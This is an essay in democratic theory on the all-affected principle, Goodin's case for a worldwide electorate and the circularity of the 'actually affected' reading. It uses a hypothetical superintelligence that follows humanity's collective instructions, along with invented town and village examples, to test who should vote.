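# The all-affected principle and a worldwide electorate under one superintelligence

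## The all-affected principle and the problem of who decides

The all-affected principle is the view in democratic theory that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Theorists propose it as an answer to the question of who makes up the demos, the group entitled to take part in a decision. This question comes before any election or referendum. A majority vote cannot settle it, because someone must already have decided whose votes to count. Two different electorates can hold properly conducted votes on the same proposal and reach opposite results.

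States mostly use borders and citizenship to determine who gets a vote. The all-affected principle relies on neither, and the political theorist Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that it gives virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything. Theorists still disagree about whether the principle requires this. Their disagreement would matter much more if one artificial intelligence, more capable than any government, came to act for all of humanity.

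### A vote on who may vote

Disputes about who belongs to the demos are common in ordinary politics. When the Good Friday Agreement, the 1998 settlement of the conflict in Northern Ireland, was put to a referendum, people in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland voted, while the government acted for citizens in Great Britain. The philosopher Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, observes that an old-style unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone, and that an Irish nationalist would have dismissed such boundaries as a kind of gerrymandering. Both could be sincere democrats who agree that the people should decide but disagree about who the people are. A similar dispute arose on a smaller scale when Stockholm held a local referendum on charging cars to enter the city. Many thought that suburban commuters,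 who would regularly pay the charge, should have had a vote.

A ballot alone cannot settle such a dispute because, as the British lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956, "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." Suppose Stockholm held a preliminary ballot on whether the suburbs may join the main one. If the organisers let the suburbs vote in it, they would be assuming that commuters have a rightful say in the matter, and if they left them out, they would be assuming the opposite. A further ballot on who may vote in the preliminary one would also need a roll of voters, and so on without end.

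The American political scientist Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983. He argued that democracy is a method by which a group governs itself, so it cannot settle the "logically prior matter" of which group that is, and its admirers should claim less for it. Whelan also saw that the problem affects every later vote. He admitted that the results of even impeccable procedures depend in part on the "inescapably undemocratic decisions that defined the community in the first place", a passage Goodin quotes in Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), a collection of working papers.

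The American democratic theorist Robert Dahl fairly complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers had almost totally neglected the question of who the people are. The economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy as a competition for the people's vote but did not say who the people were. The Danish jurist Alf Ross counted the extent of the franchise among his measures of democracy, but he meant the share of "the people" who may vote, which takes the people as given.

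Whelan's more specific objection to the all-affected principle was that someone has to determine who is affected by an issue before those people can vote on it. That decision will shape the result, so presumably the people it affects should make it democratically too. But then someone must first determine who those people are, and the regress starts again. He thought the principle was logically and procedurally impossible.

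Arrhenius answers that this begs the question, because it assumes that people must vote on who is affected. We can instead find out who is affected, using a theory of which interests count and an analysis of what the available options would do to them. He compares the principle with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. No utilitarian thinks we discover what well-being is by asking which definition would maximise it. The comparison relies on a distinction between an ideal, which is what we aim for, and a decision method, which is a workable routine for getting near it. A principle that would need a fresh electorate for every decision is unworkable as a decision method, but it may still be the right standard for judging the methods we have.

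This seems right as a reply to the charge of logical impossibility, but a practical difficulty remains, because reasonable people will disagree about which effects count and somebody has to act on one answer. Arrhenius partly concedes this in a footnote. He suggests that one might hold a single vote on what "relevantly affected" means and use the result from then on, and that intuitively the vote should involve everyone. He grants that such a vote could not take place and treats it as an ideal to approximate.

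According to the same footnote, Whelan's regress does not naturally end with an electorate that includes everybody, because nothing guarantees that the group grows at each step. The people with a stake in who votes on Stockholm's congestion charge may be the same people who have a stake in the charge. So the regress alone does not show that democracy has to begin with the whole world. That conclusion requires a principle about who should be included, and the all-affected principle is the leading candidate.

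### What touches all

The principle traces back to Roman guardianship law. When a ward had several guardians, a law of the emperor Justinian from 531 required every guardian to authorise the end of the joint guardianship, so that what touched all of them in the same way should have the approval of all. Medieval lawyers took the phrase *quod omnes tangit*, "what touches all", from guardianship law and used it to explain why representatives in early parliaments could bind the people they represented. Liberty Matters' *Magna Carta* (2015) concedes that a cynic would find this extension far-fetched, but argues that the lawyers saw in the guardianship rule a principle of due process whose rationale could reasonably cover situations that had never come up in Rome.

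The maxim also grew weaker as it spread. Bracton, the thirteenth-century authority on English common law, dropped the words "in the same way" and the requirement that all approve. He asked only that everyone touched by a matter be summoned. This turned a veto into a chance to speak, and it let a court finish its business when some of the people concerned were away on crusade.

The Roman rule applied to a closed list of guardians, and much of the modern trouble comes from the loss of that feature. An earlier proceeding had appointed the guardians, so a court knew who they were before it considered what affected them. (The rule did not require the consent of the ward, who presumably had the most at stake.) The modern principle has no such list and tries to derive one from who is affected.

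In 1970, Dahl gave the modern version of the principle its best-known wording: "Everyone who is affected by the decisions of a government should have the right ..." In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren says the principle expresses a basic intuition about what democracy is good for, namely that I should want a say in decisions that significantly affect my life. The principle also sorts many cases as most people would. In an example from Arrhenius, Icelanders should have no say over the curriculum of the school board in Waco, Texas, but they might have a claim to one over the hair spray Waco's teachers use if it destroys the ozone layer. The principle also identifies a real grievance that state borders conceal. Sweden built the Barsebäck nuclear plant on its south coast, across the water from Copenhagen, all of which lay within forty kilometres of the reactors.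 Swedes controlled the choice of site through their parliament, while Danes had hardly any democratic influence over it, even though they would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident.

Dahl thought the all-affected principle was very likely the best general principle of inclusion available, but he also raised several doubts about it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) sets these out. Three residents of a city might have the same stake in its schools but very different stakes in its zoning, which raises the question of whether two of them should have a vote on schools but not on zoning. Taken to its logical conclusion, the principle requires a separate association for every distinct set of affected people. Dahl saw something similar already in American local government, where the New York metropolitan region had 1,467 distinct political entities and the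 citizens of Fridley, Minnesota, lived under eleven layers of government.

Dahl also worried about equality. If people earn a say by being affected, those who are more affected would seem to earn a larger say, and people who pay more tax might claim one on that ground. His last doubt concerned foreigners. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in United States elections because the results had profound consequences for them. Dahl told his readers not to dismiss the jest as an absurdity and wrote that the principle had very likely "unlocked Pandora's box", but he did not say how to resolve these problems. Fung and Gray wonder whether he needed to, since the implications that looked absurd in 1970 may turn out to be positive features in a world of cross-border trade and pollution.

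Dahl's sentence attaches the right to a government. If a government's decisions affect you, you may take part in that government, presumably even when a particular decision doesn't affect you. The formula now in general use attaches the right to each decision separately, so you may take part only in the decisions that affect you. Fung and Gray also note that Dahl spoke only of governments, while many later theorists apply the principle to companies, charities and even individuals. "A say" is also less specific than a vote. It might mean a veto, a right to put proposals or a right to speak, and whether being affected entitles anyone to a vote at all is disputed.

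### Two neighbouring principles

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone bound by a law or an authority. Its test is legal, while the all-affected principle's test is causal, so a person can meet either one without meeting the other. The Danes across from Barsebäck lived with the effects of Swedish decisions but owed Swedish law no obedience. The Finnish philosopher Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, gives the reverse case from his own life: as a middle-aged academic with little property, he is subject to many Finnish legal duties that he is in no position to obey or break, and they make no practical difference to him. The all-subjected principle has the better claim to have driven the historical extension of the franchise. Olympe de Gouges appealed to it during the French Revolution when she argued that women who could mount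 the scaffold should also be able to enter the legislature. People often prefer it because they expect it to leave electorates roughly as they are, but Arrhenius doubts that it would. If being bound by a law means being liable to prosecution for breaking it, then everyone on earth is bound by the laws of South Africa, since anyone might travel there and commit a crime. He would rather treat legal subjection as one way of being affected, and *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) similarly treats the all-subjected principle as best understood as a subset of the all-affected principle. The difference between the principles could be large for an AI system. A machine that reroutes a river may profoundly affect the people downstream without subjecting them to any law or authority, because it issues them no commands.

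The all-affected principle resembles, mostly in wording, a test proposed by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, on which a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a rational discourse. As Lagerspetz reads it, Habermas's test is hypothetical, requiring only that people could accept the norm, not that they actually accept it or have any right to refuse. The test can therefore cover people who are not yet born. The all-affected principle confers a right to participate, which only people who already exist can use. A sufficiently capable AI system might accurately predict what every person on earth would accept after full discussion, and act accordingly. On Lagerspetz's reading, it could then meet Habermas's test without consulting anyone. It would not satisfy the all-affected principle, because the people affected would have taken no part in the decision.

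### One system and its decisions

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every task. Suppose that exactly one exists, that it can affect every living person, and that it acts on humanity's collective instructions.

This is a supposition, not a forecast, and it is generous to the democrat because the system does as it is told, so it matters who gives the instructions. The argument does not depend on whether the system itself should have a vote, a separate question that Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg take up in Bowman's collection. The system is *able* to affect everyone, but it does not follow that each thing it does affects everyone. Some procedure also has to turn what billions of people want into "humanity's collective instructions" that a machine can follow, and that procedure needs a list of the people whose wishes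 it will count.

Fung and Gray open with the closest case in the existing literature, the plot of Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from an enormous gun. Some regions get milder weather and others get worse storms. Foreign governments, which have no democratic way to object, send spies, and one sends soldiers. Fung and Gray hold that under the all-affected principle everyone in the world should have a say in the project. The billionaire makes a single decision, which has worldwide effects because it changes the atmosphere. A superintelligence would make a wider range of decisions, which might include both adjusting the climate and repairing a village pump.

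It helps to separate three kinds of decision. The founding decision is whether to build the superintelligence, what goals to give it and whose instructions it follows. Standing rules are policies that the system applies across many cases, such as a rule that drinking water takes priority over irrigation, or a rule about what it may do without asking first. A particular decision is a single later act, such as a choice about one town's water supply. These kinds are connected, since a standing rule about water affects what happens to the town, but a person can have a large stake in one and little or none in another.

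The two wordings of the principle now give different results. If the superintelligence counts as a government, or something close to one, Dahl's wording gives everyone the right to participate in it, because its decisions taken together affect everyone. A herder in Mongolia then seems to have standing when the superintelligence deals with a reservoir in Peru. Under the wording that considers each decision separately, her standing depends on how the reservoir affects her. Existing states make this difference matter less by leaving local matters to local bodies. Where one system handles everything, somebody has to choose between the wordings or divide up the system's business as states do.

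The boundary problem is sharpest at the founding, because the founding decision also settles whose instructions the system will follow, and so who the demos is. Humanity's collective instructions cannot settle that, for the reason Jennings gave: someone has to decide whose instructions to collect before there are any. Arrhenius's reply to Whelan offers a way forward, since we can ask without a vote whom the founding would affect. It is hard to think of a living person with nothing at stake in the goals of a system that powerful, but this answer covers only the founding decision.

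### What "collapse" can mean

The complaint that the all-affected principle collapses in a case like this may mean either of two things. One is that the principle includes everyone, so that the demos becomes a global demos, a single worldwide electorate. The other is that the principle can no longer be used to draw any boundary, which is what theorists wanted it for. The two are easy to confuse because a principle that includes everyone can seem to have no use left.

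Lagerspetz argues for the more serious objection, that the principle cannot settle where one decision-making unit should stop and another begin, although people adopted it in the hope that it would. If Goodin is right, then ideally no boundaries are justifiable. But a worldwide vote on everything is impossible, so in practice there must be some boundaries, and the principle gives no guidance on where to draw them. It doesn't even imply that we should get as close to the ideal as we can. When a decision affects all of humankind but humankind cannot practically make it, the largest available group, say the citizens of a state, is not automatically a better substitute than a town within that state. Lagerspetz's reason is that the case against handing the decision to the world may also apply to the state. He concludes that the original question of where to draw boundaries remains unanswered.

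The argument is good, but it depends on the premise that everyone must be included in *every* decision. Goodin's conclusion supplies that premise, but the inclusion of everyone in some decisions does not. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini states the principle as giving a say to all and only the people affected, and the word "only" helps draw boundaries by excluding people who are unaffected. Suppose that founding a superintelligence affects everyone alive, and that repairing a town's water main affects four thousand people. The principle gives everyone a say in the first decision and only those four thousand people a say in the second. It therefore still draws boundaries, and the first electorate includes the whole species because of whom that decision affects.

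The political theorist David Miller, whose paper appears in Bowman's collection, divides the boundary problem into constituency (who may take part in the deciding body), domain (where and to whom its decisions apply) and scope (which decisions it makes). A worldwide electorate settles only the constituency. Its scope might still be very narrow, limited to the founding decision and a few standing rules, with others deciding everything else. It also leaves open how much influence each person should have. On Arrhenius's version of the all-affected principle, that depends on how much the person has at stake, so the principle could include everyone and still give the townspeople and the rest of the world different amounts of influence.

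Anyone who argues from universal inclusion to the loss of all boundaries must therefore show that repairing the water main also affects everyone, and that how much it affects each person has no bearing on their say. A superintelligence's worldwide reach does not by itself establish either claim. Goodin's argument, which he made with ordinary governments in mind, aims to establish the first.

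## Goodin's argument that everyone should have a vote

Goodin published the argument in 2007 as *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, an article in the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. The argument does not require a town's new water main to change anything for people abroad. It requires only that the town might have chosen something else, and that anyone whom the alternatives would have affected has a claim to take part as well. Koenig-Archibugi (2016), in *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics*, gives a full account of the reasoning, which runs in six steps:

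1. The demos for a decision should consist of the people whose interests the decision affects.
2. These cannot be just the people whom the chosen option affects, because the choice depends on who makes it, and so on who is in the demos.
3. The demos should therefore include everyone whom any possible outcome of the decision would affect.
4. Someone also has to decide which options go on the agenda. The demos should therefore include everyone whom any option that might have been on the agenda would affect.
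5. For almost anyone in the world, there is some such option that would affect them.
6. So virtually everyone should have a vote on virtually everything.

### Why interests and not nationality or law

Some theorists would refuse to take the first step, because they treat the demos as given. They think a shared history, common sentiment or accident has already made a group into a people, and democracy concerns only how that people governs itself. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) calls this view communitarian and objects that a democrat who holds it has no complaint against any franchise, however narrow. On this view, it would have been a mistake to demand votes for workers, women, African-Americans or Australian Aborigines in the name of democracy, and a community where one person in a thousand votes would be no less democratic than one where every adult does. Goodin can imagine philosophers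 who would accept these conclusions, but he thinks they refute the view. According to an anonymous reader's notes posted online as *Goodin, Robert. "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives"* (2021), the 2007 article apparently made the same point about Rhodesia and the Soviet Union, which could both pass for democracies if any way of drawing up the electorate were as good as any other.

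The case for choosing voters by nationality or territory is stronger. According to the reader's notes, Goodin grants that people who live close together or share a history usually affect one another and care what happens to the community. He thinks this is why borders have seemed a sensible way to choose voters, and that borders are therefore only a stand-in for interests. *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (Goodin 2024) adds that living near people tends to make dealings with them more frequent, more varied, deeper and more certain. Goodin imagines communities whose members deal intensively with everyone within a thousand miles and with nobody beyond. He offers Japan just before Commodore Perry's arrival as a near case, though he concedes in a note that Japan probably affected other countries by cutting itself off from them. In such communities, rules based on location, effects and law would all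 select the same voters. Once people's actions regularly reach across borders, the three rules select different voters, and Goodin would keep the one based on effects, because effects on people's interests were the reason for using borders in the first place.

This argument should persuade anyone who values borders because neighbours affect one another's lives. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks a nation's common life is worth protecting for its own sake. To answer that person, Goodin has to rely on the example of the community where one person in a thousand votes.

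Goodin has a different reason for basing the vote on people's interests rather than on whether the law binds them, which he illustrates with fishing. A government's quota on its own fleet binds only domestic fishermen, but it affects everyone who fishes the same waters, since they all draw on the same fish. The all-subjected principle would exclude the foreign crews because the quota doesn't bind them. Goodin considers this a defect, because their livelihoods may depend on the quota as much as those of the domestic crews.

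Goodin's principle is about interests, so he needs a further claim to justify giving people votes. In *Democratically Binding* he says that we normally regard people as the best judges of their own interests, so the best way to enfranchise an interest is to enfranchise the person who has it. When someone cannot judge or act for themselves, such as an underage heir, he accepts a guardian as the best available substitute. It is fairly safe to claim that adults judge their own interests better than other people do. But if a superintelligence understood people's interests better than they did, a defender of worldwide voting would need another reason to insist on the vote.

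### The steps in symbols

Set notation makes it easier to see where the electorate grows. Let P be the set of all living people and O the set of options on the agenda. Let b be the baseline, which in Goodin's version is the status quo. For any option x, let A(x) be the set of people whose position under x would differ from their position under b.

Suppose the deciding body chooses option c. On the actual reading, which counts only the people affected by the chosen option, the demos is:

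D = A(c)

Nobody can use this formula to draw up a list of voters in advance, because nobody knows what c is until the vote is over. The formula also has an odd result when the body decides to keep the status quo, b. Nobody's position would change, so A(b) is empty and the decision would have no rightful voters.

The possible reading avoids both problems by collecting everyone whom at least one option on the agenda would affect. In symbols, this is the union of the sets A(x):

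D(O) = ⋃ A(x), for every x in O

The next step concerns the agenda. Let G be the set of every option that someone might have put forward, so that O is a part of G. The demos becomes:

D(G) = ⋃ A(x), for every x in G

Because O is part of G, everyone in D(O) is also in D(G). Adding options can bring people into the demos but can't remove anyone. Goodin's remaining premise is that, for almost every person in P, at least one option in G would affect that person. So D(G) is nearly the same as P.

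Goodin takes the argument up one level, extending the worldwide franchise to "any proposal or any proposal for proposals" in a passage that Lagerspetz quotes. The argument doesn't have to continue upwards, with a vote on who proposes the agenda, another on who proposes the proposers, and so on, because further levels add nobody. Any agenda that someone might propose is a selection from G, so the people it could affect are already in D(G). The electorate therefore reaches its full size as soon as we count every possible option, whereas Whelan's regress has no such stopping point.

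### A town with $600,000 to spend

Suppose a town of 12,000 people has $600,000 that it must spend by the end of the year or lose. The baseline is that the town loses the money, and to keep the count simple, assume that this makes no difference to anyone. The council puts three projects to a vote. Resurfacing Mill Lane would help the 300 people who live there. A new school kitchen would help 900 pupils and staff, 50 of whom live on the lane. A rebuilt swimming pool would help 2,500 swimmers. Of these, 350 live on the lane or belong to the school, and another 700 come from villages outside the town.

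If the town chooses the lane, then under the actual reading, the 300 residents who benefit get a vote. Under the possible reading, everyone whom any of the three projects would help gets a vote. Without double counting, that is 300 + 850 + 2,150, or 3,300 people, including the 700 villagers but excluding most of the town.

The council had also discussed two other ideas and dropped them before the vote, a $50 rebate for each resident and a flood wall to protect 5,000 people in the next town downstream. Dropping these ideas affected the people they would have helped. If we add the dropped ideas to the possible agenda, the demos consists of the 12,000 residents, the 700 villagers and the 5,000 people downstream, a total of 17,700.

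The argument doesn't limit the agenda to what the councillors happened to discuss. Lagerspetz explains that a dollar or an hour that goes to one purpose could equally well go to another. The town could, for example, give $1,000 each to any six hundred people on earth. Any living person could be one of the six hundred, so every living person is in D(G).

| Options counted | Size of the demos |
|---|---|
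| Mill Lane only, as the option chosen | 300 |
| The three projects on the ballot | 3,300 |
| The ballot, the rebate and the flood wall | 17,700 |
| Any use of the money | about 8 billion |

No option in this example affects the whole world to any noticeable degree. Each list of six hundred affects fewer people than the swimming pool does. The demos becomes universal because there are so many possible lists, and it includes everyone named on any of them. This result doesn't depend on counting trivial effects, since $1,000 is a significant sum for most of the people who might receive it. By comparison, dividing the money equally among everyone alive would give each person less than a hundredth of a cent. A rule that ignored very small effects would therefore not stop the demos from growing unless it also restricted the options.

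Lagerspetz also assumes that only negative effects, or harms, can give anyone a right to participate, and he thinks this is so clear that writers usually don't mention it. But a stranger who doesn't receive $1,000 from the town is no worse off than under the status quo. To count her as harmed, we would have to suppose that the town might do something that hurt her, or measure her loss against the money she might have had, which means giving up the status quo as the baseline. The opportunity-cost step therefore works most naturally if missed benefits also count.

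There is a good reason to count them. None of the three projects on the ballot harms anyone, so a rule that counted only harms would leave even the lane's residents and the swimmers without a vote on how to spend the money. That seems wrong, since they have something at stake. But if missing out on a new pool can give a swimmer a claim to a vote, it is hard to say why missing out on $1,000 could never give a stranger one. Anyone who defends a smaller electorate needs a reason to treat the pool, but not the gift, as a real option.

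### What Goodin concluded

Goodin expected many readers to recoil from this result and looked for ways to limit it. According to Koenig-Archibugi, the only one he found convincing was to count the people whom a possible decision would *probably* affect, not everyone whom it conceivably might. In the town, this amendment excludes a motorist who might one day drive down Mill Lane but not the strangers on the lists, because "probably" refers to what would happen if the town chose an option, not to how likely the town is to choose it. The town is very unlikely to pick any particular list of six hundred, but if it did, the people on that list would certainly get the money. The amended principle therefore remains very inclusive, as Goodin acknowledged.

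According to the reader's notes, Goodin also discussed limits on what a demos may decide. A vote of everyone who might be affected cannot settle how people run their personal lives or how businesses manage their internal affairs. According to the notes, consistency then requires either a demos with power over everything or one with power only over matters in which its members have a direct interest. The opportunity-cost step makes some limit of this kind urgent, because an hour of a person's evening is also a resource she could have spent on someone else. Without a limit, the same reasoning would give the rest of the world a vote on how she spends that hour.

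After considering these qualifications, Goodin concluded that ideally, if not in practice, nearly every person should have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world." Others would treat that conclusion as a reason to abandon the principle. As Fung and Gray understand the proposal, people would use their vote to choose representatives, not to decide every issue directly. Four years later, in *Democratically Binding*, Goodin described the natural outcome as "one big global democracy." He saw an advantage in this, because if almost every decision could affect almost everyone, a single electorate is enough for all of them, which removes Dahl's worry about separate associations. Goodin thinks it harmless to include the few people who have no stake.

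Goodin did not think a worldwide democracy was within reach. In the same paper he lists the strength of sovereign states and language barriers as obstacles, and allows that pursuing the ideal might even be morally undesirable while people have so little sympathy for distant strangers.

No reform could give a vote to future generations, whom Goodin calls "ontologically disenfranchised," but nearly everything we do will affect them, so their interests fall under his principle. He thinks that parents can be tolerable guardians for their children, but that guardianship works less well for more distant descendants. If every person has two children and a generation lasts thirty years, someone alive today will have 1,024 descendants in the generation born three hundred years from now. (Goodin gives 256, which is the figure for eight generations, not ten.) Nobody can be expected to feel a parent's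 concern for so many people they will never meet. He would instead impose duties towards the future through law, perhaps with a Commissioner for the Future to complain when a government breaches them. He thinks democracy requires some such protection and that a majority has no right to refuse it. The formula with P as the set of living people therefore falls short of his ideal, which is timeless as well as worldwide.

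As Koenig-Archibugi summarises it, the 2007 article offered two fallbacks for the world as it is. The second-best arrangement keeps existing states and adds a limited world government that specialises in hearing appeals from people affected by other states' actions. The third-best is a system of international law that obliges states to compensate people whose interests their decisions affected and who had no opportunity to take part. For example, a fishing crew that lost its catch because of another country's quota could appeal to the world government under the second-best arrangement, or claim compensation from that country under the third-best.

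These proposals are more modest than the ideal. Both seem designed for cases where a state has already acted and people can find out whom its decision actually affected. The fishing crew can point to a loss, but the billions of people who might have received $1,000 from the town cannot, and no court could hear all their claims. So in practice the proposals would probably cover roughly the people whom the actual reading picks out. That reading could not be used to list the voters before the decision, but it can be used to list the claimants afterward. The step about the agenda, which greatly enlarged the electorate, has almost no role in these proposals.

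Lagerspetz doubts that anyone can say which feasible arrangement best approximates Goodin's ideal. A utilitarian who cannot reach the best outcome can still compare the others, because in theory well-being is a single quantity. An ideal with several requirements has no such scale. Arrangement A might be closer to the ideal than B in one respect, B closer than C in another, and C closer than A in a third. Goodin's ranking of appeals above compensation is plausible, since an appeal might change what a state does, while compensation only makes up for it. But the ranking depends on a judgement about the purpose of having a say, and that judgement does not come from the all-affected principle.

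### Where the growth comes from

The shift from actual to possible effects does not by itself produce a worldwide electorate, though it is the most discussed part of the argument. In the town, it multiplied the demos by eleven but still left it much smaller than the population. The rest of the growth came from widening the agenda, nearly all of it from the assumption that the town might have spent its money on anyone. A critic who wants to keep the possible reading but avoid the global demos should therefore look closely at which options belong in G.

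Koenig-Archibugi accepts the possible reading but argues that "any possible agenda" should mean any agenda that earlier decisions still allow. If a national law has already restricted the $600,000 to roads and schools within the town, the lists of six hundred strangers are no longer options. Few people would then have a claim to vote on how to spend the money, but many more would have had a claim to take part in making the national law. Goodin's argument therefore has a gap, because everyone may be entitled to a say in setting the agenda without being entitled to vote on whatever ends up on it.

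The reply works well for a town, because a council that tried to send its budget to six hundred strangers would soon face a lawsuit. A superintelligence able to affect every living person would have a much wider actual agenda. If it assigned computing power or machinery to a reservoir in Peru, it could very likely have assigned the same resources to a clinic in Malawi. Only limits that its founders had set, or that it had since acquired, would rule out the clinic. Goodin's premise that seems most far-fetched for ordinary governments would therefore be close to literally true of an unrestricted superintelligence.

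The notation also leaves out how much each person stands to gain or lose. A(x) includes anyone whose position would change, so a person who would get a smoother road counts as much as one who would be saved from a flood. The six steps don't show that all eight billion votes should have equal weight, or that a very small effect should entitle someone to a vote.

*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* also challenges the starting premise, arguing that those who use the principle to defend global democracy have not said clearly enough what is wrong with being affected by a decision one has no part in. If being affected does not give a person a claim to a vote, it does not matter how many people the possible agenda could affect.

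Without Goodin's case against the actual reading, the argument would stop at the 300 residents of Mill Lane and would not reach the question of what else the town might have done with the money. Goodin regarded the actual reading as incoherent, but *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends it against that charge.

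## Whether "actually affected" is incoherent

Goodin rejects the "actually affected" reading because, as Koenig-Archibugi explains, it is circular. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are.

The formula D = A(c) hides this circle because it treats the chosen option c as fixed, when a different electorate might have chosen something else. Let C(E) be the option that an electorate E would choose. The actual reading then needs an electorate for which:

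E = A(C(E))

An electorate is stable if its own choice affects all of its members and nobody else. If a decision has exactly one stable electorate, the "actually affected" reading determines who votes. Goodin's charge of incoherence holds when there is no stable electorate or more than one.

### A waste tip and a clinic

Two invented cases show how each of these failures can happen. A county needs a new waste tip, which must go beside one of two villages, Northby with 400 voters or Southby with 300. The baseline is the villages as they are now. The tip would harm only the village next to it, and everyone votes in their own village's interest.

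If only Northby votes, it puts the tip beside Southby, which affects 300 people who had no vote. If only Southby votes, it puts the tip beside Northby, which affects 400 people who had no vote. If the villages vote together, Northby's majority sends the tip to Southby, and the decision doesn't affect 400 of the 700 voters. Wherever the tip goes, it affects exactly one whole village, so only a whole village could be a stable electorate, and the first two cases show that neither village is one.

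The same county has money for one clinic, which would benefit only the village that gets it. If Northby votes alone, it gives itself the clinic, and the decision affects only Northby. If Southby votes alone, it does the same. Each village on its own is therefore a stable electorate.

| Who votes | Where the tip goes | Whom the tip affects | Where the clinic goes | Whom the clinic affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
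| Northby | Southby | Southby | Northby | Northby |
| Southby | Northby | Northby | Southby | Southby |
| Both | Southby | Southby | Northby | Northby |

Under the actual reading, two electorates are legitimate for the clinic vote, and there is no reason to prefer either. Whichever village organises its ballot first gets the clinic, and its residents can truthfully tell the other village that the vote did not change their situation.

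Arrhenius imagines a case with the same structure as the tip. The United States decides to resume atmospheric nuclear tests. It can hold them above the Nevada desert, where the fallout would reach only Americans, or near the border, where the wind would carry it only to Mexicans. The government holds an American referendum, and the voters choose the border. Arrhenius uses the case against the view that a state's existing territory should settle who votes, and it works well for that purpose. But there is no good remedy under the actual reading. If the vote went instead to the Mexicans whom the referendum harmed, they would presumably choose Nevada, and the Americans would then have a grievance.

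### Why better forecasts do not help

Knowing more about the future would not remove the circle. Suppose the county asks a superintelligence to draw up the list of voters, and the system can predict perfectly how every possible group would vote and what would follow. It would produce the table above, where the people who vote are the people affected in no row for the tip and in two rows for the clinic. Since its predictions would already be complete, the system would need a further rule to choose the voters, and the actual reading doesn't contain one.

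Forecasts do help with some decisions. If every possible electorate would choose the same option, the only stable electorate is the people that option affects, and a good enough forecaster could list them in advance. The circularity also disappears if every option affects everyone, because the same people are affected whichever option wins.

Miller made the charge in 2009 with a less tidy example, and Arrhenius added numbers to it. One policy would give group X a benefit of 10 and group Y a loss of 10. Another would give X a benefit of 5 and leave Y unchanged. Compared with the status quo, the first policy affects both groups and the second affects only X.

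If X votes alone, it chooses the first policy, which also affects Y. If Y votes alone, it chooses the second, which affects only X. If both groups vote, the larger one decides. If X is larger, the joint electorate chooses the first policy, which affects everyone who voted, so the joint electorate is stable, and no other electorate is. If Y is larger, the joint electorate chooses the second policy, which affects only X, and no electorate is stable.

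This means that the members of Y belong to a stable electorate only when they are going to be outvoted. If there are enough of them to vote down the harmful policy, it never affects them, so they had no claim to vote. This is a worse defect than the circle itself, because they lose their right to take part whenever they could use it to protect themselves.

The number of stable electorates also depends on how generous people are. If each village in the county would have kept the tip to spare the other, both would have been stable electorates. It is hard to see why anyone's claim to a vote should depend on people's generosity.

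### The people whom the other option would have affected

Lagerspetz gives the simplest example of the problem. A decision has two alternatives, one of which would change only A's situation and the other only B's. Under the actual reading, A gets the vote if the first alternative wins, and B gets it if the second does. Lagerspetz thinks it more plausible that the decision affects the interests of both, whichever alternative wins, and he takes the intuition to be that both should participate.

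He blames a purely causal idea of affecting someone. On the standard accounts of causation, as he describes them, something that did not happen cannot be part of a causal chain. A decision therefore affects only the people whose actual situation it changes, for example by changing their opportunities. A different vote would have given Southby a clinic, but not getting one is a non-event, so on this view nothing happened to Southby.

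The circle prevents the actual reading from picking out the voters. Lagerspetz presents the case of A and B in support of Goodin, but it also suggests that the actual reading would pick out the wrong voters even if someone broke the circle. For instance, the county could adopt a rule that when two electorates are stable, the larger one votes. Northby would then decide where the clinic goes, and the procedure would no longer be circular. But Southby could still reasonably complain that it had a clinic at stake and no say.

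Someone who thinks that only harms can give people a claim to a vote might not be persuaded by the clinic example, but the tip example should still trouble them. Each village risks serious harm, and if we consider only where the tip ended up, we treat the village that escaped as though it had never been at risk.

### Attempts to rescue the actual reading

In his 2012 article, *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, the political theorist David Owen defends an "all actually affected" version of the principle against Goodin's charge of incoherence. He then discusses how to specify the choice set, the range of options that the principle should consider. Owen thinks that affected people are generally owed a justification rather than a vote. He uses the principle to select voters only for what he calls the "pre-political" demos, which decides whether to set up a polity. Once the polity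 exists, a version of the all-subjected principle determines who belongs to its demos.

Limiting the principle to this one decision leaves fewer occasions for the circle to arise, but it could still arise there. If the pre-political demos voted against forming a polity, that vote, like any other vote for the status quo, would have no rightful voters on the actual reading. Any defence of this kind therefore depends heavily on the choice set. Once the options are specified, "actually affected" can refer either to what the winning option did to a person or to what the person really had at stake in the choice between the options. The second meaning avoids the circle, because a person can have something at stake before anyone votes.

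Arrhenius relies on this second meaning in his reply to Miller. He thinks Miller reads the principle uncharitably by measuring effects against the situation before the decision. For Arrhenius, a choice affects you if its possible outcomes differ in value for you. The members of Y end up at −10 under one policy and at 0 under the other, so they have 10 units at stake whichever policy wins. The affected group therefore depends only on the choice people face, not on how they vote. In the county, both villages have a stake in both the tip and the clinic, so both vote on each.

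This answers the circle well, but it abandons the actual reading as Goodin defined it. Arrhenius counts people whom an unchosen option would have affected, as the possible reading does. His test differs from D(O), the set of people whom at least one option on the agenda would move from the status quo, only in that it compares the options with each other. Suppose the tip will add $20 to every household's tax bill wherever it goes. Measured from the status quo, either site affects every household in the county. But a household in a distant town pays the same $20 either way and has nothing at stake in the choice of site, so Arrhenius's test excludes it.

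If keeping the status quo is one of the options, even this difference disappears, and the two tests select exactly the same people. Anyone whom some option would move from the status quo then has a stake in whether that option wins. And if two options differ for someone, at least one of them must differ from the status quo for that person.

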